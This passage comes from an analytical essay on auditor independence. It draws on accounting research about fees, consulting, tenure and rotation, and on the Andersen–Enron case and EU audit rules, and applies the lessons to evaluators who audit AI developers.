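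Andersen's clients left after the Enron scandal, but it is unclear how many would have left because of a bad audit alone. The firm had also destroyed Enron documents, for which US prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice. Ernst & Young and Deloitte abandoned merger talks with Andersen, citing the unresolved legal claims.

Some of Andersen's auditors kept their clients when the firm collapsed. Rival firms bought some of its local offices, and Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, found that some companies followed their old audit team to its new firm. Companies whose shareholders had more reason to worry about managers' conduct were more likely to break with the team. So the firm could forfeit almost its entire bond while some of its partners kept much of their business, which makes the bond a weaker deterrent for the people who decide what to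 report.

### The size of the office

Andersen's failure is a single case, and nobody can tell from the fees alone whether the Houston auditors missed Enron's faults or chose not to report them. Researchers have looked for the same problem across many offices.

A year before Enron collapsed, Francis (2000), who held a professorship named after the large audit firm KPMG, sent the SEC a study he had written with Kenneth Reynolds, in which they argued that auditors did not treat large clients leniently. They used the letterheads of 1996 audit reports to assign 6,747 companies to 499 local offices of the largest firms. Each firm's biggest client accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the combined sales of all the firm's clients, but the average client accounted for about 8 per cent of the combined sales of its local office's clients.

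Francis and Reynolds found that auditors were, if anything, stricter with clients that were important to the office. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, a client whose share of the office's business was 10 percentage points higher had about 13 per cent higher odds of receiving a going-concern warning, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. More important clients also had slightly smaller abnormal accruals. They concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed their fear of losing a big client.

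The study's measure of client importance is flawed because it uses the logarithm of each client's sales as a stand-in for the fees the client pays, which shrinks the differences between clients. On this scale, a company with $100 billion in sales counts for only about one and a half times as much as one with $141 million. A client's share therefore depends mostly on how many other clients the office has, so the study provides little evidence about offices dominated by one very large client.

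Yu's dissertation, *The effect of big four office size on audit quality*, which led to a well-known paper by Francis and Yu (2009), covers 6,568 annual audits from 285 offices between 2003 and 2005. Clients of larger offices had smaller abnormal accruals and were less likely to report profits that just met a target, and the larger offices were more likely to issue going-concern warnings. These differences persisted after Yu controlled for each client's size relative to the office, which suggests that an office's dependence on its clients does not fully explain them. Auditors in a large office may also have more experience and more colleagues to consult.

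Francis, Michas and Yu (2013), in *Office Size of Big 4 Auditors and Client Restatements*, then tested this result and found that clients of larger offices had fewer restatements. The office findings are more persuasive than the comparison between large and small firms, because offices of the same firm share its name and methods. But they are hard to reconcile with the earlier result that offices were stricter with the clients that mattered most to them, since those clients tended to be in small offices. The flawed measure may explain the conflict, or auditors may have changed their behaviour after Enron.

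### What a large accounting firm's size would show about an AI audit

A large accounting firm that did a bad audit of an AI developer would put its other business at risk. If it had 2,300 other clients, a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, and would lose just 1 per cent of those clients if it were, its expected loss would be more than twice an average client's quasi-rent. A specialist with five clients has much less other business to lose. But this calculation overstates the accounting firm's incentive to audit honestly if the developer is worth much more than an average client, or if the developer's main investors also buy the firm's services. The firm's financial clients might also not care about a mistake in an AI audit. Its AI team could still depend on two or three developers, as Arthur Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron, so readers need to know how much of that team's work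 comes from the auditee.

A firm's size is even weaker evidence of whether it could find a dangerous capability. A large audit firm's experience with records, interviews and internal controls would help it check whether a developer followed its own safety policy, but would not help it much in drawing out a capability that the developer's tests had missed. Large firms spread their investments over thousands of clients, but they invest mostly in methods for examining accounts. A small evaluator that has tested many frontier models may have spent more on methods for finding dangerous capabilities.

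A large firm can hire specialists, and some evidence suggests this helps in ordinary audits. Between 2009 and 2014, among offices of the four largest firms, those that employed proportionally more non-accountants had fewer restatements. A large firm could also subcontract to a specialist evaluator, which would combine the firm's larger bond with the evaluator's skill. The reader would then need to know what the specialist found and whether the specialist could object publicly if the firm left something out of the report.

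## What do an auditor's fees reveal?

Listed companies in the United States have to publish what they pay their auditors. A large fee may be a sign of thorough work, which is expensive, but it also gives the auditor more to lose by upsetting the client. An investor can't tell from the size of the fee whether to be reassured or worried. Readers of AI audits are worse off, since the contracts are usually confidential and a developer can compensate an evaluator in ways that don't appear on an invoice.

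### What the money pays for

Simunic (1980) modelled the lowest fee that an auditor can afford to accept. Behrend, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality*, describe this as the cost of the auditor's effort plus the losses it expects to suffer later because of the audit, for example in lawsuits. Anything the client pays beyond that is profit, so

fee = (hours × cost per hour) + expected liability + profit.

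Suppose two evaluators each charge $1 million for an audit, neither expects a lawsuit, and an hour of work costs each of them $250. One works 4,000 hours and makes no profit, while the other works 1,000 hours and keeps $750,000. The first does four times as much work for the same fee, and the second has a large profit to protect if the developer will need another audit next year.

A high fee can be a sign of both diligence and dependence. The hard-working evaluator's 4,000 hours are about a year's work for two people. If the developer dismissed the evaluator, and it took six months to find them other work, it would lose about $500,000 paying idle staff. A non-profit evaluator would face the same loss because it also has salaries to pay.

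A high fee may also mean that the auditor expects trouble. Liability depends partly on effort, because a careful auditor is less likely to miss something that leads to a lawsuit. Suppose an auditor that did no work would expect to lose $2 million in court, and every 1,000 hours of work halves that expected loss. At $250 an hour, its total cost is lowest, at about $1 million, when it works between 2,000 and 3,000 hours. But if the expected loss started at only $200,000, doing no work would be cheapest. An evaluator that nobody is likely to sue is in much the same position unless it has other reasons to work hard.

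Low fees are just as ambiguous. The auditor may be efficient, may be planning to do very little, or may be accepting a loss now to win profitable work later. *Audit Fee Econometrical Models*, a review of research on audit pricing, cites two US studies covering 1979 to 1995 in which a client's first audit cost 24 per cent less than later ones. This fits DeAngelo's account of low-balling, but it doesn't show that discounted audits are worse. An auditor that never expects to profit from a client has no commercial reason to hide that client's faults, so a fee that stays low could protect the auditor's independence but leave it too little money to look for faults.

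### Unusually high and unusually low fees

Large companies pay more for audits than small ones because there is more to check. Researchers therefore estimate what each company would normally pay and treat the difference between the actual fee and this estimate as the "abnormal" fee.

Choi, Kim and Zang (2010), in *Do Abnormally High Audit Fees Impair Audit Quality?*, modelled the fees for 9,815 annual audits of US companies between 2000 and 2003. They predicted the logarithm of the fee from the company's size, complexity (such as the number of business segments and whether it operated abroad) and risk (such as losses and debt). They also accounted for other factors, including whether the auditor was one of the four largest firms. The model explained about 81 per cent of the variation in fees. Where it predicted a fee of $277,000, about the average, the middle half of actual fees would run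 from about $203,000 to $379,000.

The $379,000 fee in this example might include $102,000 of extra profit. Alternatively, the company's records might have been so disorganized that the auditor needed hundreds of extra hours, or the auditor might have seen a risk that the model left out. Researchers disagree mainly about which of these an abnormal fee represents.

Choi and colleagues favour the explanation that unusually high fees reflect profit for the auditor. Among companies that paid more than predicted, those that exceeded the prediction by more had larger abnormal accruals, which suggests laxer auditing. Among companies that paid less than predicted, they found no significant relationship. Combining the two groups also showed no significant relationship, which might explain why several earlier studies found none. They cite an estimate by Kinney and Libby that Enron's audit fee for 2000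 was two and a half times the normal level.

They acknowledge that complicated companies might both pay higher fees and have larger accruals, and that they had no data on audit hours to rule this out. They argue that complexity would not explain why the relationship appears only among companies with high fees. This is fair but not decisive, because complexity might matter only once it is severe.

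South Korean companies publish audit hours as well as fees, which allows a better test. Behrend and colleagues studied 10,173 annual audits there between 2003 and 2012 and included expected hours in their prediction of the fee. Unusually high fees then had no significant relationship with audit quality. Unusually low fees were associated with larger abnormal accruals and with profits that more often met or beat analysts' forecasts, which can also be a sign of manipulation. Lee and Choi (2023), in *Abnormal audit fees and accounting quality*, likewise found that the apparent harm from high fees in Korea disappeared once they controlled for hours.

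So at least some of the apparent overpayment was probably payment for work. But Korean companies paid less than 30 per cent of what US companies of similar size paid, so a fee that was high for Korea may still have been too low to tempt an auditor.

The Korean result for low fees held whether auditors worked more or fewer hours than expected. Behrend and colleagues suspect that auditors under price pressure send less experienced staff, but they could not check this because their data did not divide the hours by rank.

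Studies of restatements contradict each other more directly. Blankley, Hurtt and MacGregor, in *Abnormal Audit Fees and Restatements*, found that companies with higher abnormal fees were less likely to restate their accounts. They suggest that the auditors of companies that restated had worked too little or underestimated the risk. But Hribar, Kravet and Wilson, in *A new measure of accounting quality*, found that unexplained fees helped predict fraud, restatements and letters from the SEC querying a company's filings. They treat the unexplained fee as information about the client's accounting. An auditor that sees weak records may charge more to audit them, in which case the high fee is a warning about the auditee and possibly a sign that the auditor is careful.

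Part of the conflict may be statistical. Some researchers control for whether a company misstated its accounts the year before, and *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* shows that this can bias the result when auditors change their fees in response to the correction. If auditors charge more once a company has admitted an error, then among companies with a recent misstatement, those paying high fees will tend to have already fixed the problem. High fees will then seem to prevent errors, even if auditors only raised them after an error was found.

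Another test is whether a company with a high fee pays less after changing auditors, as it should if the fee was profit from a cosy relationship. Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2015) found that abnormal fees tended to persist after a change of auditor, which suggests that they mostly reflect the cost of auditing that company. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) accepts that some clients cost more to audit but argues that auditors also have different pricing structures, so part of an abnormal fee is due to the auditor.

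An unusually low fee seems to be somewhat better evidence of a poor audit than an unusually high one. AI evaluators may also face few lawsuits, which would make them more like Korean auditors than American ones. But nobody can yet calculate an abnormal fee for an AI audit. Choi and colleagues needed thousands of published fees to estimate about twenty influences on price, and far too few AI audits have known prices for anyone to do the same.

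### Consulting for audit clients

Accounting firms also sell tax advice, computer systems and other services, and Enron paid its auditor more for these than for the audit. A client can use consulting work to put pressure on its auditor, because cancelling a consulting contract attracts less attention than dismissing the auditor. But an auditor that has worked on a client's tax affairs may understand its accounts better and find more errors.

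*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) gives evidence for the first view. It used fees that companies had only recently begun to disclose in their statements to shareholders. Companies that paid more for non-audit services had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to report profits slightly above expectations. Companies that paid higher audit fees had smaller abnormal accruals and were less likely to report such profits. Higher non-audit fees were also associated with lower share values, which suggests that investors cared about them.

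Other researchers soon disputed this. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the result depended on choices in the research design. Once they adjusted accruals for each company's performance, they found no systematic evidence that consulting had led auditors to tolerate inflated profits. They also found no significant link between consulting and meeting analysts' forecasts. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that financially distressed companies that paid more for non-audit services were no less likely to receive a going-concern warning.

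Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) obtained unpublished fee data for 1995 to 2000, which let them separate the types of service. Companies that bought financial information systems or internal audit work from their auditor were not significantly more likely to restate their accounts. Those that paid more for tax services restated less often, as one would expect if auditors learned something useful from tax work. But the remaining, unspecified services had some association with restatements, so the study does not show that all consulting is harmless.

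These results differ partly because the studies measured different kinds of failure. An auditor might let a client adjust its profits by a few per cent where the rules leave room for judgement, but still refuse to approve accounts that are plainly wrong. Consulting work would then affect accruals but not restatements. Adjusting for performance matters because fast growth or financial trouble may lead a company both to buy a lot of advice and to have unusual accruals, even if its auditor isn't lenient.

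Researchers also measured dependence in different ways. Suppose one company pays its auditor $100,000 for the audit and $300,000 for consulting, and another pays $10 million for each. Consulting is 75 per cent of the first company's payments and 50 per cent of the second's, but the second pays 33 times as much for it. Neither figure shows how much profit the auditor makes or how much the partner in charge stands to lose. If consulting corrupts a few auditors with very large contracts, an average across thousands of companies could easily miss them.

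In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the non-audit services that auditors could sell to audit clients, so most of the evidence about the riskiest services comes from before the ban. Mendoza College of Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* (2018) describes research by Erik Beardsley, who found that some firms seemed to be turning back to non-audit work and thought this was partly because audits had become less profitable. If he is right, a client that bargains hard over its audit fee may weaken the audit, both by reducing the hours spent on it and by making the auditor keener to sell other services.

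### The European caps

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) limits what auditors may earn from "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. According to its preamble, this is because both the level and the structure of fees from one client can threaten an auditor's independence. The regulation also bans contingent fees, which depend on the result of the audit.

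If an auditor has sold a client permitted non-audit services for at least three consecutive years, one cap limits the fees for these services to 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the last three years. If a company paid €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million for its audits, the auditor could charge it up to €770,000 for other services in the following year. Enron paid $27 million for other services, which was 108 per cent of its $25 million audit fee and would have broken this rule unless its earlier audits had cost much more.

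Auditors may not provide some services to their clients, whatever the fee, including bookkeeping, taking part in management decisions, and designing financial controls. An auditor that designed a control would later have to judge its own work, even if the fee were small. PANA's *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026), a guide from Poland's audit regulator, describes the fee cap and these bans as a single system of safeguards.

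A separate rule limits dependence on one client. If a client has supplied more than 15 per cent of the auditor's total fees in each of the last three years, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss with it how to protect the auditor's independence. The committee must consider having another auditor review the work before the report comes out. If the share stays above 15 per cent, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years.

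The 15 per cent threshold is lenient by DeAngelo's reasoning. With the earlier values of p and f, an auditor that gets 15 per cent of its quasi-rents from one client expects to lose only 28 cents for every dollar it saves by hiding a fault. The rule also applies to the firm as a whole, so it would not have caught the Houston office's dependence on Enron.

Another weakness of the 70 per cent cap is that a client can stay within it by paying more for the audit. If Choi and colleagues are right that excessive audit fees compromise auditors, this would satisfy the rule without solving the problem. Still, an accountant can check the figures used in both rules, whereas nobody outside the audit firm can measure a quasi-rent.

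A specialist AI evaluator whose only income was audit fees would find it very hard to meet a 15 per cent limit. It would need at least seven developers paying about equally, and there may not be that many at the frontier. Income from other sources would help, but only if it didn't come indirectly from the same developers.

### How a developer can pay without paying a fee

An evaluator that refuses cash may still accept free use of the developer's models or compute credits, which pay for processing on the developer's computers or a partner's. If it can use these only to test the developer's system, the developer is covering an expense of the audit, and the evaluator would lose little if they ended with the audit. If it can also use them for its own research, they are income. Their list price may then understate how much the evaluator depends on the developer, because it can't buy early access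 to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to provide it.

A grant gives a developer more influence over an evaluator that hopes for a renewal. The developer cannot take back an unconditional grant it has already paid out, even after a critical report, but the prospect of a renewal gives the evaluator a reason to be careful about criticizing the developer. The same applies to a foundation's grant if the developer or its founders have a say in what the foundation funds.

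Donations from a developer's staff are harder to assess. The company cannot simply cancel them, and some employees may donate because they want someone to scrutinise their employer. But employees often own shares in the company, so a damaging report could cost them money. If they donate shares and the auditor keeps them, it will own part of the company it is auditing.

Developers also pay outsiders for advice and for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A team that has spent months attacking a model will probably audit it better, much as tax work may help an accountant. But a team that helped design a safeguard should not later report on whether it works, for the same reason that European auditors may not design their clients' financial controls. It also matters whether the red-teaming contract is worth more than the audit.

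These payments add up. For example, an evaluator might have a cash income of $5 million a year. One developer pays it $500,000 for an audit and $500,000 for red-teaming, and provides credits worth $1.5 million for the evaluator's own research. The developer's staff donate another $1 million, and the remaining $3 million in cash comes from unconnected donors.

| What the reader counts | From the developer and its staff | Evaluator's total resources | Share |
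|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | $0.5 million | $5 million | 10% |
| Audit fee and red-teaming | $1 million | $5 million | 20% |
| The above and research credits | $2.5 million | $6.5 million | 38% |
| The above and staff donations | $3.5 million | $6.5 million | 54% |

The evaluator could truthfully say that audit fees from this developer were only 10 per cent of its income. The 54 per cent probably overstates the developer's influence, because it includes the staff's donations as if the company controlled them. But a reader who sees only the 10 per cent figure wouldn't know to ask whether the developer has influence beyond its fees.

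### Which figures an evaluator would have to publish

For the audit itself, a reader would need to know:

- the fee, and whether any of it depends on the findings, the release date or the developer's approval of the report;
- the hours worked and what they cost, ideally divided by seniority;
- what the evaluator spent on computing and outside experts, and what the developer supplied free.

These figures distinguish the two $1 million audits, since one evaluator reports costs of $1 million and the other $250,000. The hours are used here to separate payment for work from profit, but they also deserve a closer look as evidence of effort. The figures can be manipulated. For example, an owner can hide a profit by paying herself a larger salary, so it would help if someone independent checked the accounts.

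The evaluator would also have to publish its total income and the share that came from the auditee, including any money it knows came from the auditee's major investors and staff. It should list non-cash support separately and explain how it valued that support, because adding doubtful valuations to cash would make the total look more exact than it is. If the evaluator also advised the auditee, readers need to know what the advice was about and what it cost.

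European auditors already have to publish a yearly breakdown of their revenue from audits of public-interest entities, other audits, permitted non-audit services to audit clients, and non-audit services to other clients. They disclose the revenue from each public-interest client only to the regulator. Publishing only totals makes some sense for a firm with thousands of clients, but if an AI evaluator with three clients did the same, readers couldn't see the most important fact, which is how much of its revenue came from the developer whose system it had just passed.

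An evaluator can publish ranges, such as 5 to 15 per cent of income, if it worries that exact prices would help its competitors or weaken its position in negotiations. Ranges preserve most of the information. The figures should cover several years, because a first-year discount can make a client look unimportant just when the evaluator is counting on its future business. For the same reason, the evaluator should disclose any further work the developer has promised or is discussing. An evaluator that charges $100,000 for an audit while negotiating a $2 million contract has much more at stake than its fee suggests.

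## Does a long relationship with the auditee help or compromise an audit?

The longer an auditor expects to keep a client, the more future income it risks by upsetting that client. Outsiders can't see how long the auditor expects to keep a client, but they can often see how long the relationship has lasted, because auditors of listed companies in the EU have to state this in their reports. A twenty-year relationship could mean that the auditor knows the business thoroughly or that it has stopped asking hard questions.

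### What changes as the years pass

A new auditor has to find out how the company records its sales, which departments keep poor records and where errors have occurred before. An auditor that already knows this needs less time overall and can focus on the places where faults are likely. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes a study of 21,855 annual audits between 2000 and 2013, which found that the four largest US audit firms needed less effort as the relationship lengthened but charged more. Smaller firms passed some of the saving on to their clients. This is the kind of evidence that Simunic and Stein thought was missing from DeAngelo's argument. It also means that a large firm's quasi-rent probably grows as it learns about the client, so the firm has more to lose by reporting a fault as it gets better at finding one.

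A long relationship with a client could also make an auditor less reliable for reasons other than money. The auditor's staff may come to like and trust the client's managers. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, warns that if an auditor repeats the same tests every year, managers may learn to predict them and hide errors where it won't look. A long-serving auditor also has a reason to defend its earlier judgments, which a new one doesn't. For example, an evaluator that passed a developer's safeguard in March and discovers in September that the safeguard never worked must either admit the mistake or find a reason to call the problem minor.

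The benefit and harm of a long relationship can cancel out. Suppose an auditor in its first year has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a serious fault and a 90 per cent chance of reporting one it discovers. By its tenth year, the chance of discovery has risen to 75 per cent and the chance of reporting has fallen to 60 per cent. Audit quality, measured as the chance that the auditor both discovers and reports the fault, is 45 per cent in both years, but the new auditor needs more time with the system and the long-serving one needs protection from client pressure.

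Famous cases are a poor guide to whether a long relationship does more to help or to compromise an audit. *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* mentions Equity Funding, Comptronix and Crazy Eddie, frauds that lasted several years and seem to show the danger of auditors getting too close to their clients. It cautions that such failures can mislead unless one also considers how repeated audits affect the auditor's effort and deter fraud. Famous cases leave out the frauds that managers decided not to attempt because the auditor knew the business too well.

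It also matters whether one counts the tenure of the audit firm or of the people doing the audit. A firm may be in its twentieth year with a client while the lead partner, who runs the audit and signs off on it, is in her first. The firm's files and commercial interests carry over, but she has no friendships with the managers and no earlier judgement to defend. Conversely, when some Arthur Andersen clients followed their old audit team to another firm, the firm's tenure restarted at one year although the same people came back.

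### Firms that stay for many years

Most early studies found worse results at the beginning of a relationship. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the largest firms, matched on industry and size. Accounts were of lower quality when the auditor had served for two or three years than for four to eight, and they found no decline at nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that were not. Fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years, and they found no evidence that it was more likely after a long tenure. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) also found lower-quality earnings among companies with newer auditors.

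Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, used a more direct measure: an international audit firm's internal reviews of 265 US audits, in which reviewers had assessed 55 activities. First-year audits took more hours but received the lowest ratings. According to the summary in IFAC's *Research Insights*, audits of public companies then improved slowly and were best after more than 13 years, while audits of private companies improved quickly, then declined until they were no better than first-year audits.

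Bell and colleagues suggest that the market and regulators kept the auditors of public companies disciplined. If so, AI evaluators, whose work few outsiders check, may be more like the auditors of private companies. But the data came from a single firm in 2003, and 80 per cent of the 120 first-year clients had come from Arthur Andersen. Without those clients in the sample, first-year audits were no longer worse than the others.

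Nearly all of these studies also face a selection problem, because companies with poor accounts may quarrel with their auditors and replace them more often. Suppose half of companies are careful, keep an auditor for 15 years and have errors in 2 per cent of their accounts. The other half are troubled, change auditor every three years and have errors in 8 per cent. At any time, a fifth of the careful companies and all of the troubled ones are in their first three years with an auditor. The error rate is therefore 7 per cent in the first three years and 2 per cent after that, even though no audit got better or worse with time.

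Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, found that audit relationships that would turn out to be long already differed from short ones at the start, in ways related to audit quality. When they compared each pair of company and auditor only with itself in other years, they found no evidence that quality changed with tenure. This removes much of the support for the claim that new auditors do worse work, but it doesn't show that long-serving auditors do worse work either.

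The best evidence against long tenure is that longer-serving auditors take longer to discover errors. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, studied companies that had corrected their accounts and counted how many annual reports contained each error. They measured the auditor's tenure when the error began, so that a long-running error could not itself make the tenure look long. Errors lasted 9.4 per cent less time under newer auditors than under auditors of medium tenure, and 6.4 per cent more under longer-serving ones. Within the first ten years, each extra year of tenure prolonged an error by about 2 per cent, which is only about two weeks for an error that would otherwise last two years.

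When Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to change auditor whether or not their accounts were good, which provided a further test. Among companies with errors that began in 2000 or 2001, Singer and Zhang found that Andersen's former clients corrected them sooner than similar companies that kept their auditor. The new auditors may have been extra careful because a disgraced firm had approved the accounts. But some of these new auditors were the old team at a new firm, which would have made the benefit of a fresh look seem smaller than it was.

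These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Zhou and colleagues. A long-serving auditor could be as good as a new one at preventing errors, but slower to recognise an error it has already accepted.

### Partners and inspectors

US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five consecutive years and stay off that audit for another five. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the US audit regulator to study more than 17,900 annual audits of 3,333 companies by six large firms between 2008 and 2014. The data included 3,852 partner changes and the hours and fees for each audit.

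One study compared each company with itself over time and found almost no relationship between the audit partner's tenure and audit quality, whether it measured quality by accruals, fraud scores, warnings or inspection findings. The main exception was that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a new partner arrived, which would fit with new partners catching some old errors. Serious findings in the audit firms' internal inspections were slightly more common later in a partner's term, but this could easily be due to chance.

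The study is large enough to detect quite small effects, so the average partner probably doesn't get much worse within five years. It can't show what would happen in year 12. *Does increased Audit Partner Tenure reduce Audit Quality?* (Manry, Mock and Turner, 2008) included partners who had served for more than seven years and found smaller abnormal accruals among their small clients, but it had only 90 observations.

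Gipper and colleagues also found that audits took more hours and earned lower fees in a partner's first year, and that hours fell and fees rose over the following years. Hours more likely fell because partners had learned the job than because they had become complacent, since audit quality did not fall too. At larger companies, the incoming partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one before taking over, which lets the firm change partners without losing what the old one knew.

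Partners' early departures were more informative about audit quality than their tenure. Restatements and adverse inspection findings were more common before early partner changes that weren't explained by retirement, promotion or another evident reason. Gipper and colleagues infer that firms remove some partners because their audits were poor. If a lead evaluator leaves an AI audit halfway through the usual term and nobody explains why, a reader has some reason to doubt the earlier reports.

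An individual inspector may become complacent even if her employer does not. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied US government inspections of medical-device factories and found signs that inspections became less useful when the same investigator returned to a plant. Factory inspection is closer to model testing than an audit partner's work is, because the investigator examines the plant herself. Someone who has tested three versions of a model may try the attacks that worked before and overlook a new weakness. Her employer can send a colleague instead and still keep the client.

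### Compulsory rotation in Europe

Since 2016, the EU has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Countries may allow up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender for the audit, or up to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The old firm then can't audit the company for four years. Lead partners must leave the audit after at most seven years and can't return to it for three. The European Commission argued that changing the partner alone was not enough, because a new partner would still be under pressure to keep the firm's client. It also hoped to give smaller firms a chance to compete.

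A term limit reduces the financial pressure on an auditor only towards the end of its term. If an auditor makes $10,000 on each later audit, being dismissed after the first of ten costs it $90,000, and being dismissed after the ninth costs it $10,000. After the tenth, it has no future audits to lose, but its replacement starts with $90,000 to lose. An auditor near the end of its term might also work harder for fear of what its successor will find, or it might move its best staff to clients it can keep.

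Rotation has drawbacks too. The company has to hold a competition and explain its business to new auditors, who may make mistakes while they learn. Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, used a model of the audit market to estimate the effects of compulsory rotation. The model predicts more misstatements, partly because new auditors do worse work and partly because auditors put less into relationships that have to end. But in the model, longer tenure improves audits, an effect that Zhou and colleagues failed to find.

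The strongest evidence that a new auditor takes a fresh look comes from key audit matters, the issues that European auditors considered most significant in each audit and must describe in their reports. Federsel compared these from year to year in 6,103 annual reports from 29 countries between 2018 and 2022. The topics changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only in its first year, and they changed only slightly when a new partner took over.

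A new auditor's list of topics may be no better than the old one, since the new auditor may have dropped something important. Research on whether rotation improves audit quality is mixed. Federsel cites a study of Italy, where companies must change both audit firms and audit partners periodically. In that study, only changes of partner improved audits.

Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics' *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), written for the European Commission, concluded that the wider reform had made auditors more independent but had not affected competition as intended. Company audit committees and, to a lesser extent, auditors said that rotation had improved quality, but these are participants' opinions. Audit costs fell for most companies that had not regularly held tenders before. This may reflect healthy competition, or first-year discounts that leave less money for the work. *Auditor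 Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compared the affected companies with unlisted ones, with the US and with Italy, which had required rotation since 1975. It estimated that the hoped-for fall in the largest firms' dominance was limited or absent.

### When auditors go to work for the client

Tenure measures also miss auditors who leave to work for the client. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the client before she leaves. Once she has moved, she knows how her former employer does its testing, and her former colleagues may be reluctant to challenge her.

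Menon and Williams (2004) found larger abnormal accruals at companies where a former partner of the audit firm had become an officer or director. Lennox (2005) found that companies were more likely to receive clean opinions if their executives had once worked for the audit firm. Former auditors may keep better accounts, which would explain the clean opinions but not the larger accruals. Together, the results justify some suspicion that the auditors were lenient, though neither proves it.

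The usual remedy for auditors taking jobs at companies they audit is a cooling-off period. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. The wait can reduce a former auditor's influence over later audits, because the firm may change its tests and some old colleagues may leave during that year. It does less to stop auditors from going easy on a company in the hope of being hired. If the new job would pay an extra $200,000 a year for ten years, waiting a year reduces the total gain by only a tenth.

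A one-year wait would probably protect test methods better in AI than in accounting, because the methods change faster in AI. It would do less to weaken friendships, and it would not address a former employee's shares in the developer. People also move from developers to evaluators, bringing rare knowledge of how developers train and test models. They should not audit systems they helped build. Barring them from all work on their former employer would be safer, but an evaluator with 20 staff might then have nobody who understands that developer's systems.

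Cooling-off periods for partners who rotate serve a different purpose, which is to stop a partner from handing over the audit for a year and then returning. They can also leave a gap. Gipper and colleagues cite a warning that, if the period is short, a partner can stay in contact with the client as a "relationship partner" until she is allowed back.

### Tenure when the model changes every few months

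An AI evaluator's knowledge of a particular model may be out of date by the next release, but its knowledge of the developer's staff, records and safety procedures will last longer. The faster knowledge becomes obsolete, the sooner an evaluator stops gaining much from repeated audits. Suppose each audit teaches an evaluator one unit of useful knowledge, and half of what it knows becomes obsolete before the next audit. Its knowledge can never exceed two units, and it reaches 1.75 units, 88 per cent of that maximum, after three audits. If only a tenth became obsolete each time, as might happen in accounting, the maximum would be ten units. The evaluator would have 27 per cent of that after three audits and would go on learning for years.

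The case for keeping the same evaluator for many years is probably weaker in AI than in accounting, because the evaluator's knowledge goes out of date faster while friendships and awkward past judgements can still compromise the audit. However, nobody has measured how quickly that knowledge ages.

A relationship's length in years also exaggerates how well an evaluator knows a developer. Four people who test a developer's models for two weeks, twice a year, will have worked about 1,900 hours after three years. The median audit in Gipper and colleagues' data took about 6,500 hours in a single year. Few evaluators are therefore likely to know a developer as well as an accounting firm knows its client after one audit.

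Compulsory rotation among evaluators would be difficult because so few organisations can do the work. If only three were qualified, each would expect to audit the same developer again before long, and would know that any evaluator whose mistakes it exposed would later examine its own work. That could make evaluators more careful, or less willing to criticise one another. A developer could get much of the benefit of a fresh look by keeping its evaluator and having a second one test one release in three.

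Short contracts are not a substitute for rotation, because an evaluator that needs a new contract for each release can be dropped after any critical report. A three-year contract that covers every release in that period, and that neither side can cancel or renew, would let the evaluator learn the developer's systems without worrying about being rehired. The contract would also have to guarantee access, since a developer that can't dismiss an evaluator could still give it only two days with each model.

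### Which tenure figures are worth having

A reader can learn very little from the year in which an evaluator first worked with a developer. Even in accounting, where researchers can compare thousands of companies, they disagree on whether a long relationship helps or harms an audit. A recent change of evaluator is just as hard to interpret unless the reader knows why it happened. The developer may have wanted a fresh look or a more favourable report.

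The number of audits and hours would be more useful, because they indicate how much the evaluator could have learned. The number of consecutive audits with the same lead and the same testers would also be useful, and a reader can compare it with the date when somebody new last examined the system. The evaluator should say when its contract ends, whether the developer can cancel it early and whether it can be renewed, since the pressure comes from work it could still lose. It should also list any staff who have moved between it and the developer in the past few years, with their roles and dates. If an evaluator reports that it is in its first year with a developer, but its lead tester spent the previous four years testing the same developer's models for someone else, the reader should treat this as the fifth year of the relationship.

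## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A contract that the developer can't cancel would protect an evaluator that writes a critical report, but the developer could still choose an evaluator known for leniency. That would give every other evaluator a reason to seek the same reputation. The best evidence on whether changing who chooses and pays the auditor makes audits more truthful comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

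### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator.

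*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards that the system had on paper and that an outsider could have found. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm had to leave a factory after three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

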